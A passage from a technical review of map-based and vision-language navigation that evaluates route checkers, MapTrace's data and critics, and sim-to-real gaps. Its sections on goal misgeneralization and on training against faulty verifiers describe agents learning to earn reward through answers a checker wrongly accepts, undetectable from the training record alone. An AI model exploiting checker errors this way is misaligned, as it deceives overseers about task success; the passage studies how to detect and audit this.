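In a second test, each agent sometimes drew its action at random from its own probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. When the agents did this with a probability of 0.8 at each step, NavGRPO lost 2.7 points of SPL and ScaleVLN lost 8.0. This comparison is harder to interpret because reinforcement learning may have made NavGRPO more confident, in which case random draws would change fewer of its actions and it would have fewer mistakes to recover from. Even in the first test, the two agents' least probable actions could lead to different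 places. Placing both agents at the same wrong viewpoints would give a fairer comparison of their recovery.

### Going back to before the mistake

DAgger's corrections can contradict the instructions. If the directions say to walk straight but the agent has gone too far to one side, the expert's correction may be to turn around. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* calls this instruction-state misalignment and argues that such examples confuse the agent about what the words mean.

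Its method, BudVLN, first lets the agent attempt each instruction once, taking its preferred action at every step. If the attempt succeeds, the agent samples three more attempts and trains with GRPO. If it fails, the program returns the simulator to the farthest point along the reference route that the agent reached properly. A planner then supplies the correct actions from there to the goal, and the agent learns to produce them, with the first few actions weighted most heavily. This procedure is called retrospective rectification. Failures include straying more than 3 metres from the reference route, facing more than 120 degrees the wrong way, making no progress for 60 steps, and stopping in the wrong place or not at all.

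The method would correct the mistake at (1,1) by returning the agent to (0,1) and teaching it to go down. This matches the directions for route B, which don't include DAgger's "left". But the agent gets no example of what to do if it ends up at (1,1) again.

The results on unseen R2R-CE buildings were close:

| Training | SR | SPL | GPU hours of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 50.5 | |
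| DAgger | 57.1 | 50.7 | 114 |
| Rectification without GRPO | 57.2 | 50.1 | not given |
| Full BudVLN | 57.6 | 51.1 | 27 |

Over 1,839 test episodes, the full method succeeded in about 9 more episodes than DAgger and 11 more than the starting model. Differences this small could easily be noise. The better-supported advantage is a saving of about three quarters of the computing time. On RxR-CE, the success rate rose from 52.9 to 56.1, but the paper gives no DAgger result for comparison.

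DAgger's gains aren't always so small. SimpleVLN's variant raised SR by 7.5 points on R2R-CE. Contradictory instructions are a plausible explanation for DAgger's poor result, but this comparison doesn't establish it. BudVLN also didn't force its agent off the route, so the agent's ability to recover remains untested.

### New buildings

VLN benchmarks measure the effect of a new building with two test sets. In the R2R versions described in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the "seen" set has new instructions in the training buildings, and the "unseen" set has instructions in other buildings. A much higher score on the seen set suggests that the agent has learned features of particular buildings that don't carry over to others.

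Success rates can drop sharply in unfamiliar environments. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow written directions, reports that agents trained on the OpenFly benchmark had a success rate of 33.2 percent in seen environments and 10.7 percent in unseen ones, a drop of about two thirds. These are drone scenes, so the drop may differ for indoor robots. The survey also describes an early test with a real robot, which succeeded in 46.8 percent of attempts with a map made in advance and 22.5 percent without one.

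The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021) provides a warning about this. Sadek and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot in a furnished castle and an office building. The robot knew the distance and direction to its goal, and had to find a passable route using its camera and depth sensor. The researchers trained agents in simulation on scans of 72 other buildings, on a scan of the test building, or on both, and left part of each test building out of the training data.

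In the real office, the agent that was trained only on other buildings reached the goal on one of five routes in the "seen" region and four of five in the "unseen" region. It had trained in neither region, so the difference came from the routes or from chance.

Across the 21 routes in the two buildings, the numbers of successes were:

| Training | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
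| 72 other buildings | 18 | 16 |
| Scan of the test building | 18 | 16 |
| Other buildings, then the scan | 21 | 20 |

Training on many buildings and then on the target building worked best, although the advantage on the real robot was only four routes. The totals also hide large differences between buildings, so a result from one building is weak evidence about another. From simulation to the real building, the agent trained only on other buildings went from 8 of 11 successes to 11 of 11 in the castle, but from 10 of 10 to 5 of 10 in the office.

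For models that plan on a map image, the change is an unfamiliar map rather than an unfamiliar building. Xu and colleagues' image planner mostly failed on larger grids, as Ariadne did on longer mazes.

### Altered images and motion

Even in a familiar building, a change to the robot or its camera can cause failure. Suppose a robot follows the embodied version of route A without using its camera, and each of its turns ends 1 degree too far clockwise. After its first two corners it is 12 degrees off course, and it walks into the hedge after about 2.4 metres. A robot with a working camera could correct its course, but only if it has learned to respond to such errors.

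RobustNav, an older benchmark, introduces these disturbances one at a time. According to *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), it applies seven changes to the images, such as motion blur, a cracked lens and low light, and three changes to motion (a constant bias, drift and a failed motor) in 15 test scenes. The agents' performance fell considerably. Researchers tried training agents on altered images and letting them adapt to unlabelled images from the new conditions, but *Knocked Off Course* (2026) reports that these methods recovered only part of the performance lost to the visual changes.

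Newer agents have the same weakness. *NavTrust* (2026) tested seven recent methods with altered colour images, depth readings and instructions, and found that their performance dropped substantially. It also tried four ways of making agents more robust and reported improvements on a real robot.

Standard VLN simulators move a camera through a building. To study the effect of a robot's body, Wang, Xia and colleagues built VLN-PE, which simulates humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots that can collide, fall over or get stuck. Existing agents' SR fell by a relative 34 percent on this platform, which would take an agent from 50 to 33. The tests excluded routes with stairs because the walking controllers couldn't climb them reliably, so the figure doesn't include failures on stairs.

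Camera height accounted for most of the variation between robots. Agents that used only colour images got much worse in low light, while those that also measured depth were more reliable. Training one agent on data from several robots helped it work on all of them.

A simulator's contact rules can also allow movements that a real robot can't make, such as sliding along walls. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, argue that lenient contact rules still hide such movements in current VLN tests. They train agents to predict paths that a robot can physically follow and to choose the less risky ones. Under strict contact rules, this training substantially reduced failures from collisions without lowering success.

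### From simulation to a real robot

A real robot can face all of these changes at once. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. It divides the causes into differences in what the robot senses and in how it moves and touches things.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* reported in 2026 that a method using a single model and colour images succeeded in 61 percent of attempts in simulation but only 22 percent in ten real scenes, a gap of 39 points. A system that divided the work between levels succeeded in 51 percent of real attempts, but its sim-to-real gap can't be calculated without its score in simulation.

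A test like this shows how well a robot works in practice, but not why it fails. The scenes, lighting, camera and floor may all differ from those in training. To find the cause, researchers could scan the real scenes, run the same routes in simulation, and add the differences one by one.

Wong and colleagues group the usual remedies into three kinds. Designers can measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match it. They can vary the lighting, textures, friction and delays during training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the agent has experienced. Or they can train the agent to adapt after deployment. Each remedy helps with changes in sensing or motion, but none necessarily teaches the agent its goal.

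### A goal that has moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent to find cheese in a maze, given an image of the maze. The training mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The reward was simple and correct. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which uses the same kind of maze, gives the reward as 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else.

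The researchers then put the cheese in random places, but the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it used that ability to reach the wrong place.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything useful. Suppose the goal on the small map was always at (4,0) in training and is now at (4,3). An agent that has lost its ability to navigate might walk into the building or wander around the start. An agent with the wrong goal still follows a passable route with no wasted moves, route A to (4,0), but gets no reward.

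To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing a fixed goal rather than one following a simple rule that reacts to the cell ahead. On a 20-by-20 grid, this probability was 99.99 percent for paths to the old goal and 7 percent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The researchers constructed these paths for the test, so the result supports the measure but not a claim about the maze agent. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

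In goal misgeneralization, unlike reward hacking, the unwanted behaviour earns little reward. Yadav and colleagues' looping agent collected extra reward, but the mouse gets none at an empty corner. During training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward, so training did not favour either. Changing the 10 in the formula to 100 would not help. The agent needs training mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner.

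In a second experiment, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random instead of in a fixed position. In the test, the agent could go to a red line or a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer meant, because the yellow line fits both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing". The paper reports the same preference in simpler five-by-five mazes. It also notes that an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is, on its own, weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

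Varying the goal's position during training can fix the first kind of failure, but some tasks need more variation than others. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the far right, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere. The maze agent's performance in fully random mazes improved as Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

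## Checking one route against the map

The maze agent that runs to an empty corner still follows a passable route, so a check on a single route has to test where the route ends as well as whether the ground it covers is passable. A program can run this check on any finished route, however the agent was trained, if it has the required start and goal and either a correct traversability mask or a correct list of connections.

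### Points, segments and width

For a VLM that writes coordinates, the check has five steps:

1. Read the coordinates from the answer and convert them to pixels. Reject the answer if this fails.
2. Compare the first point with the required start and the last point with the goal, within a stated tolerance.
3. Look up every point in the mask.
4. Look up the ground along every segment between consecutive points.
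5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with every obstacle enlarged by half the traveller's width.

In *CoFL* (2026), a method for navigating from written instructions, each position is a pair of fractions, u across the image and v down it. The pixel's column is u times the image width and its row is v times the height, both rounded down. On the small map, (0.9, 0.125) gives column 4 and row 0, which is the goal.

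Small mistakes at this stage can reverse the result. If the program swaps row and column, the open cell (2,1) becomes (1,2), which is in the hedge. *CoFL* uses 1 for obstacles and MapTrace uses 1 for passable ground, so a program that confuses the two conventions accepts the points it should reject. *CoFL* also moves any point outside the image to the nearest edge. A validity check should reject such a point instead, because the edge may be passable and the moved point would then pass.

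The tolerance in step 2 can leave a gap between the required start and the first written point, and another between the last written point and the goal. The program should test each gap as an extra segment.

On the small map, if the answer lists only the two ends of the line through the building, the line passes step 3 but fails step 4. The simplest way to test a segment is to sample points along it, but the points have to be close together. *CoFL* resamples each route to 100 evenly spaced points. On a route 2,000 pixels long, those points are about 20 pixels apart, so a wall 5 pixels thick can fall between two of them. Oh avoids this problem in the driving evaluation by treating the path as a continuous line and calculating where it intersects the boxes around obstacles. With a mask, a program can instead list every pixel that the segment crosses.

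A robot's width matters even when no segment of its route enters a building. The route (0,0), (1,1), (3,1), (4,0) cuts both corners of route A. Its diagonal segments touch the building at two corners without entering it, so a traveller with no width could get past, but a robot of any width would hit the building.

*EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) tests for this with a robot 0.6 metres in diameter. A VLM sees one first-person image of a room with numbered points and lists the points to visit in order. The program enlarges every obstacle by 0.30 metres and accepts a segment only if the robot could move straight along it without a collision. The next table compares this test with a version in which the robot has no width, using percentages of routes.

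| | No width | Robot 0.6 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: every segment legal | 72.5 | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra: legal and ends at the goal | 41.7 | 10.0 |
| Ten models together: first segment legal | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Ten models together: every segment legal | 49.4 | 8.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best results of the ten models, none of which had special training for the task. Both versions use the same images, targets and numbered points, but the prompts differ. The models therefore wrote new routes for the robot, so the drop doesn't come only from applying a stricter test to the same routes. A check has to cover the whole route, as the bottom two rows show. With the robot's width included, the first segment was nearly always legal, but fewer than one route in ten was legal throughout.

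A program can account for width and still not check the segments between points on a route. *LIME* (2026), which trains a model to move a camera, requires the camera to stay at least 0.15 metres from the scene's surfaces, but tests only its position after each move, so a long move could pass through a thin wall. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham and Luong, 2026) points out that the usual scores for whether embodied agents reach the goal and follow the route provide little information about collisions.

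### Checking named places and connections

When a route is a list of places rather than coordinates, the program checks the connections between places instead of pixels. In *CapNav*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a VLM a video tour of a building and ask it for a route for a particular traveller, such as a wheelchair user or a sweeping robot. A route is valid if every place exists, every consecutive pair is directly connected, the route starts and ends where requested, and no place appears twice. The last condition is stricter than map validity because it rejects passable routes that double back.

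The program then calculates the share of the route's connections that this traveller can use. People had labelled each connection by moving a body of the right size through a 3D scan. A route with nine usable connections and one staircase scores 0.9 for a wheelchair user, who still can't complete it. In these buildings, a wheelchair user can use 71 percent of the labelled connections but can complete only 48 percent of the tasks. A map-validity check should therefore require a share of 1.

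ReasonMap's checker, which supplies the correctness reward in RewardMap, does the same job for transit routes. It first splits the answer into legs, each with a line, a departure stop and an arrival stop (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Can MLLMs Guide Me Home?*). An answer in the wrong format scores zero, even if it contains the right route.

The published algorithm in *REASONMAP* then requires the first leg to leave from the requested start and the last leg to arrive at the requested destination. Each leg must use an existing line, and both of the leg's stops must be on it. At every transfer, the arrival stop of one leg must be the departure stop of the next. The algorithm allows small differences in names, so it treats "Line 1", "Route 1" and "1" as the same line.

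Here is how the algorithm would evaluate some answers to the earlier question about travelling from Airport to Museum. Harbour is another stop on the Blue Line, and Terminus is another stop on the Red Line.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red Line to Central, Blue Line to Museum | Correct | Every condition holds |
| Red Line to Central, Green Line to Museum | Wrong | Museum is not on the Green Line |
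| Red Line to Central, Blue Line from Harbour to Museum | Wrong | The legs don't join |
| Red Line to Terminus, Red Line back to Central, Blue Line to Museum | Correct | A detour is still a legal route |
| The right legs with invented stops along the way | Correct | The algorithm ignores intermediate stops |

Intermediate stops count only in a separate quality score, which compares the answer with reference routes from map services and uses the best match. For questions about the number of stops on each leg, the score gives up to 4 points per leg and deducts in proportion to the error. An answer of 4 stops where the reference has 5 gets 3.2 points. For questions about the names of the stops, the score combines the number of correct names with the overlap between the answer's list and the reference list. A correct route also gets a bonus large enough to put it above any incorrect one.

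The correctness test may accept wrong routes on lines that split into branches. It checks that both stops are in the line's list, but not that a train runs directly between them. If the data list both branches under one line, the algorithm would accept a journey from one branch to the other without changing trains.

The result of the check also depends on the quality of the data. Models extracted the lines and stops from the map images, and people corrected the output. Three experts found errors in about 16 percent of the questions and reference answers, and the team then corrected those errors.

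### Similarity is not validity

Another check, which may seem easier, is to compare the route with a correct one and accept it if the two are close. MapTrace compares routes using a DTW distance, which pairs points on the two routes as nDTW does and adds up the straight-line distances between them. The paper calls this distance NDTW, but unlike nDTW it is an error, so lower is better.

The next table compares several routes on the small map with all seven cells of route A, before any scaling. The last column gives the verdict on each route for a robot 0.6 metres wide, assuming each cell is a metre wide.

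| Route as written | DTW distance from route A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, all seven cells | 0 | Passable |
| (0,0), (1,1), (3,1), (4,0) | 3 | Hits two corners |
| Route A, corners only | 4 | Passable |
| Line through the building, all five cells | 5 | Blocked |
| Line through the building, start and goal only | 7.1 | Blocked |
| Route B, all eleven cells | 12 | Passable |

The five middle points of route A are each one cell from the line through the building, which gives the line a distance of 5. Route B has five points two cells from route A and two points one cell away, which gives it a distance of 12. The forbidden line therefore looks much better than the lawful detour. Dividing both distances by the length of route A doesn't change their order.

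No distance cut-off would separate the passable routes from the others. A cut-off of 4 accepts the route that hits the corners, and a cut-off below 3 rejects route A itself when the answer lists only its corners. Resampling both routes to the same number of evenly spaced points would prevent that rejection, but the measure still wouldn't account for walls.

Some benchmarks add a penalty for unsuitable ground. In *NaviTrace* (2025), a VLM draws a path on a photograph, and the score combines DTW distance, endpoint error and a penalty that depends on the traveller and the surface. The penalty made the score agree better with human preferences, but it is averaged along the path, so a path with 1 percent of its length inside a wall gets only 1 percent of the full penalty for walls. Any reward that treats passability as a preference has the same weakness.

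### How MapTrace makes its training data

Panagopoulou and colleagues needed thousands of maps with correct routes, and few such maps are available for research. Their program makes the maps itself, in four stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes short descriptions of zoos, malls, museums and other places, and an image generator turns them into maps.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the pixels of each map by colour. Gemini, in the role of "mask critic", judges which groups show walkable ground, and the program merges those groups into a mask.
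3. The program divides the mask into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and connects neighbouring blocks that contain passable ground.
4. It picks two points at least 200 pixels apart, finds the cheapest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and removes points that barely affect the path's shape. Gemini, now as "path critic", looks at the path drawn on the map and accepts or rejects it.

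These steps don't guarantee that a route is valid on the map, even if the mask is perfect. A path can include a block if just one of the block's 16 pixels is passable. The program counts a step between two such blocks as about 95 times its length, but it doesn't forbid them. Removing points from a path can also make it cut a corner. The paper describes no exact test of the shortened path against the mask, so the path critic has to catch these errors visually.

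The resulting set had 23,000 paths on 4,000 maps, with 20,000 of them for training and 3,000 for validation. Panagopoulou and Goyal later released 2 million examples from the same program.

Two people inspected a sample of 200 paths. They rated 58 percent as high quality and 18 percent as low quality, meaning the path crossed something like a building or repeatedly left the walkways. If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 4,100 low-quality paths. These percentages are rough because the two people often disagreed. The paper calls their agreement moderate, but the reported kappa of 0.36 is only "fair" on a common scale.

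The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 27B for five passes through the data, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The models learned to reproduce the stored coordinates, including those of the bad paths, and nothing during training tested routes the models produced themselves.

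### What MapTrace's results measure

The test used MapBench, with 96 real maps, 1,573 questions and routes drawn by people. The last column of the next table shows the paper's "success rate".

| Model | Average DTW distance | "Success rate" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-mask baseline | 0.79 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.19 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.32 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before → after training | 1.29 → 1.13 | 88.3 → 94.7 |
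| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before → after training | 1.29 → 0.87 | 98.1 → 98.3 |

The "success rate" counts every answer that contains coordinates the program can read and has a defined DTW distance, even if the route crosses impassable ground. A straight line through an elephant enclosure counts as a success. Panagopoulou and Goyal describe the figure as the share of valid, parsable paths, which readers could easily misunderstand, so "answer rate" would be a clearer name.

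Gemma's gain of 6.4 points therefore shows that it produced usable coordinates more often. Flash's gain of 0.2 points equals roughly three questions and is smaller than the difference between two of the paper's measurements of untrained Flash, 98.1 and 99.05 percent.

The DTW distance is better evidence that training improved the routes. Flash's distance fell on all nine types of map, most clearly on trails, where it halved from 1.28 to 0.64. In malls it barely fell, from 0.77 to 0.74. The average distance was also lower when coordinates had four decimal places (0.87) than when they had two (1.14). On a map 2,000 pixels wide, two decimal places can only specify positions 20 pixels apart, which may be wider than a corridor.

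The paper doesn't report the share of routes that were map-valid, before or after training. The closest evidence is an inspection of the 50 routes from fine-tuned Flash with the highest DTW distances. Of these, 26 percent detoured into impassable ground, 14 percent drifted off the path early and then returned, and another 14 percent reached a dead end and left the path to get to the goal. At least 27 of the 50 routes therefore left passable ground at some point.

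Another 14 percent stayed on passable ground but were longer than necessary. These seven routes are real examples of the route B problem, because the measure ranked them among the worst answers.

### The baseline with the lowest error

The colour-mask baseline, which uses no learning, has a lower average distance than any of the trained models. It groups pixels by colour, treats the result as a mask and runs Dijkstra's algorithm. The baseline answered about 1,155 questions and fine-tuned Flash about 1,546, so their averages cover different questions and don't show that the baseline draws better routes.

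The baseline probably fails when the colours on a map don't form a connected path, as the road-mapping model in *PathPainter* did. Maps like this may also be harder for a VLM. If so, the comparison has a selection effect, because the baseline's average leaves out many of the hardest questions while Flash's includes them.

A rough calculation shows that the effect could explain the whole difference. Suppose Flash answered every question the baseline answered, and both averaged 0.79 on those. Flash's overall average would still be 0.87 if it averaged 1.11 on the extra questions. That is plausible for harder maps, and lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on the whole test. Flash could also be better or worse than the baseline on the shared questions. The published averages don't show which is true, but comparing the two on the shared questions would.

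Panagopoulou and colleagues use the same effect to explain why Gemma's distance rose on some types of map after training. This is less convincing for urban maps, where the distance rose from 0.97 to 1.53. If the answer rate for urban maps rose by 6.4 points, as it did overall, the newly answered questions would need an average distance of about 9.3 to account for the whole rise. The answer rate may have risen more for urban maps, or Gemma may have got worse at them.

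Reporting the share of all questions that received a map-valid route would avoid the selection effect, because unanswered questions would count as failures.

### Models as critics

An exact check needs a correct mask, which many real maps don't have. MapTrace instead uses models, called critics, to judge the picture. Panagopoulou and colleagues reviewed 120 of the path critic's decisions by hand and found 76 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 8 percent. For the mask critic, they reviewed 200 decisions and found 83 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 9 percent.

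These figures aren't enough to calculate how many of the accepted paths were invalid. That depends on how many invalid paths the critic saw, which the paper doesn't report, and on what the 8 percent is a share of. A false-positive rate is normally a share of the invalid paths, but the paper's wording could also mean a share of all decisions. With 76 percent accuracy, the possible results include the following.

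| Invalid paths among those judged | Invalid among those accepted, if 8% of invalid paths got through | Invalid among those accepted, if 8% of all decisions were false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 12% | 19% |
| 80% | 73% | 67% |

Inspectors rated 18 percent of the paths in the finished data as low quality. If these are the invalid paths that got past the critic, about 59 percent of the paths given to the critic were invalid on the usual reading, or 48 percent on the other. This is only a rough estimate, because the inspectors' standard for low quality may differ from the standard in the audit.

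The mask critic's instructions allow it to rate a mask as "good" if more than 60 percent of the marked area is walkable. A mask that includes a lot of lawn or road can therefore pass, and a path across the lawn would then be valid on the mask but not on the map. The 200 decisions used to measure the critic's accuracy also came from only 20 maps, so they are less informative than 200 independent ones.

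Both critics sometimes rejected thin but valid paths. This is a modest problem when building a dataset because the program can generate more maps, although the data will contain too few narrow passages. If reinforcement learning used the critic's verdict as the reward, it would penalize the model for correctly using a narrow passage.

A critic can also have high overall accuracy while missing most violations. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to judge individual segments from routes it had written. It recognized 308 of 318 legal segments but only 21 of 59 illegal ones. Its overall accuracy was still 87 percent because most of the segments were legal. Four people judging a different set of short routes from the same kind of image recognized 91 percent of the legal routes and 84 percent of the illegal ones, so the images usually contain enough information to tell them apart.

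Astra may have had difficulty partly because the segments were its own. It had presumably chosen them because they looked passable, so the illegal ones were the ones it was most likely to misjudge again. A critic built on the same model as the policy could have the same problem, since both would tend to misread the same walls.

### Training against a checker that makes mistakes

A checker's mistakes distort the score when it only measures a finished model, but when it supplies the reward, the policy can learn to produce the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this problem in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward. Its experiments don't involve navigation, so they are evidence about the mechanism but don't show how often it affects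 navigation agents.

They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$p_G = p\,(1 - q)$$

The average reward is p, which doesn't depend on q. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward goes up by half, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.42 to 0.36. In general, correctness falls whenever

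$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1 - q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate at which accepted errors replace correct answers, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers.

Suppose the checker for the small map skipped the segment test, and a GRPO group contained route A, two copies of the line through the building, written as start and goal only, and one unfinished route. The rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each accepted answer would get an advantage of +0.58, and the update would reinforce the line through the building twice and route A once. In the simplest example from Moya and colleagues, with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, whichever accepted answer starts out more likely becomes even more likely relative to the other.

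They also prove that the training record can't, in general, reveal the problem. The prompts, answers, rewards and updates in the record would all be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so a monitor that sees only the record can't tell the two cases apart. Knowledge about the task can distinguish them, and in navigation a good mask and a segment test would provide that knowledge.

In a language-model experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the others wrong. The model was first trained on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the checker accepted, and answers that it rejected, and then went through 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent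 were correct.

The researchers then added audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. They used the audits to make accepted errors less likely while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of the test answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of the accepted answers.

The experiment made cheating unusually easy, because the hint contained a wrong answer that the checker would accept and the model had already practised giving such answers. The assumption that the checker never rejects a correct answer also doesn't fit MapTrace's path critic or ReasonMap's format rule. Moya and colleagues note that their limits on detection still hold without this assumption, but their guarantee for the correction does not.

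MapTrace used its critics only to filter data, so its results don't show what a policy would learn if the critics supplied its reward. Anyone who tries this could audit a random sample of the accepted routes, either by hand or, on maps with a trusted mask, with an exact test. If 100 audited routes contain no errors, the error rate among all accepted routes is probably below about 3 percent. The audits need to continue throughout training, because the policy may later learn to make errors that it never made at the start.

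## Checking whether the agent uses the map

An audit can confirm that a route is map-valid, but not how the agent found it. If every training example used the small map, a policy could learn to write route A without looking at the picture and still pass every check. On a real map, a model may remember the city, guess, or rely on a layout that many places share.

Researchers have to test the policy itself to find out whether the agent uses the map. They can remove the map, replace the picture with a correct description, close one passage, or collect enough routes to reconstruct the map those routes imply.

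### Removing the map

Feng and colleagues gave six VLMs the ReasonMap transit questions with and without the map image. The table shows weighted accuracy in percent. The two Doubao models are versions of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5.

| Model | Short, with map | Short, no map | Long, with map | Long, no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.7 | 16.4 | 24.2 | 15.7 |
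| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 12.8 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Doubao-115 | 34.2 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 |
| Doubao-415 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 46.1 | 17.2 |

The models that did best with the map also lost the most accuracy without it. *REASONMAP* concludes that strong performance requires reading the map, and the evidence supports this for the Doubao models, which lost at least half of their accuracy.

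The remaining accuracy must come from memory or guesswork. The cities are real, and a model may have learned their transit lines from text. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy varied between cities with equally difficult maps, and attributed part of this to how well known a city is and the language of its station names. Guessing also helps, because 181 of the 312 test questions need no transfer. If each city had ten lines and the model named one at random, it would get about a tenth of those questions right, or 6 percent of the whole test before weighting.

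Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored slightly higher without the map, which Feng and colleagues interpret as reliance on prior knowledge. The differences are about two and five questions, so it is safer to conclude that the map had no measurable effect on this model's scores.

None of the six models had been trained with reinforcement learning on these maps, so their results don't show how much the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies on the map. GRPO raised that model's score on long questions from 7 to 26 percent, but part of the gain could come from better use of what it already remembered, since the 72B model scored 15.7 percent on those questions with no such training and no map. Running the trained 7B model without the map would show how much.

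The test doesn't show what a model does when the map is present, since it may read a route off the map even when it could have remembered the route. A missing image is also an unusual input, and might lower the score for reasons unrelated to the map's content. Giving the model a map of a different city would help separate the effect of losing the map's information from the effect of a missing image.

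### Replacing the picture with a description

A model that fails with the map may have misread it or planned badly. To separate these causes, researchers can replace the picture with a symbolic description, a text that gives the exact positions of the start, the goal and every obstacle. For the small map, the text would include the six blocked cells. If a model gives the line through the building when given the picture but route A when given the text, it probably misread the picture. If it gives the line both times, misreading can't be the only problem.

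*Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on FrozenLake, mazes and MiniBehavior, the same three tasks that Xu and colleagues used. Averaged over the tasks, the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 11.2 percent of the time from pictures and 36.9 percent from symbolic descriptions. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 17.2 to 43.1 percent. Replacing the picture with a correct description raised each model's success rate by about 26 percentage points, but both still failed more than half the time, even though they no longer had to interpret an image.

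Xu and colleagues had attributed most of their text planners' failures to misreading. The two findings are compatible because Xu's team fine-tuned its planners on the tasks, while Luo's team tested models without such training.

Luo and colleagues then trained the 4B model to read positions from pictures. Its score for recovering the state rose from 29.2 to 43.1 percent, but its success rate when planning from a correct description fell from 35.2 to 24.3 percent. Its success rate from pictures still rose from 11.2 to 17.7 percent, so the drop in planning would not have been visible from that rate alone. GRPO on the untrained model raised the success rate from pictures to 16.2 percent, which could reflect better reading, better planning or both.

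The full method, MGSD, adds a second stage in which the model answers from the picture while a frozen copy of the original model receives the true state and a correct plan. The model learns to match the copy's probabilities at every token. This brought the success rate to 30.5 percent. On a separate set of diagnostic tasks, the trained model succeeded 32.4 percent of the time from pictures and 37.9 percent from correct descriptions, so most of its remaining failures probably come from planning. The 5.5-point gap may understate how many failures come from misreading pictures, because the model had practised answering from pictures and not from descriptions.

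This comparison helps explain failures, but it doesn't show that a successful answer came from the picture, because a guess or a remembered route can succeed with either input.

### Closing one passage

A more direct test is to change the map and check whether the agent's route changes. The tester gives the agent the same start and goal on two copies of a map, one with a passage open and the other with that passage closed. If the agent's route used the open passage, closing it should force a new route. Otherwise, the old route is still valid, and it is still the shortest if it was before, because closing a passage can't create a shortcut.

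On the small map, the tester can close row 1 beside the hedge, as in the earlier penalty example. The next table compares an agent that reads the map and takes the shortest route with one that has memorized route A.

| Map | Agent that reads the map | Agent that memorized route A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Route A | Route A, valid |
| Row 1 closed | Route B | Route A, blocked |
| Row 3 closed | Route A | Route A, valid |
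| Both closed | Refuses | Route A, blocked |

A test on the original map can't distinguish the two agents, and neither can a test with only row 3 closed. But the row 3 edit is needed as a control, because an agent might write a different route whenever the picture looks unfamiliar.

A VLM may also write different routes for the same picture, so the tester should sample several answers for each version and compare the shares:

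$$\Delta = P(\text{uses the passage} \mid \text{open}) - P(\text{uses the passage} \mid \text{closed})$$

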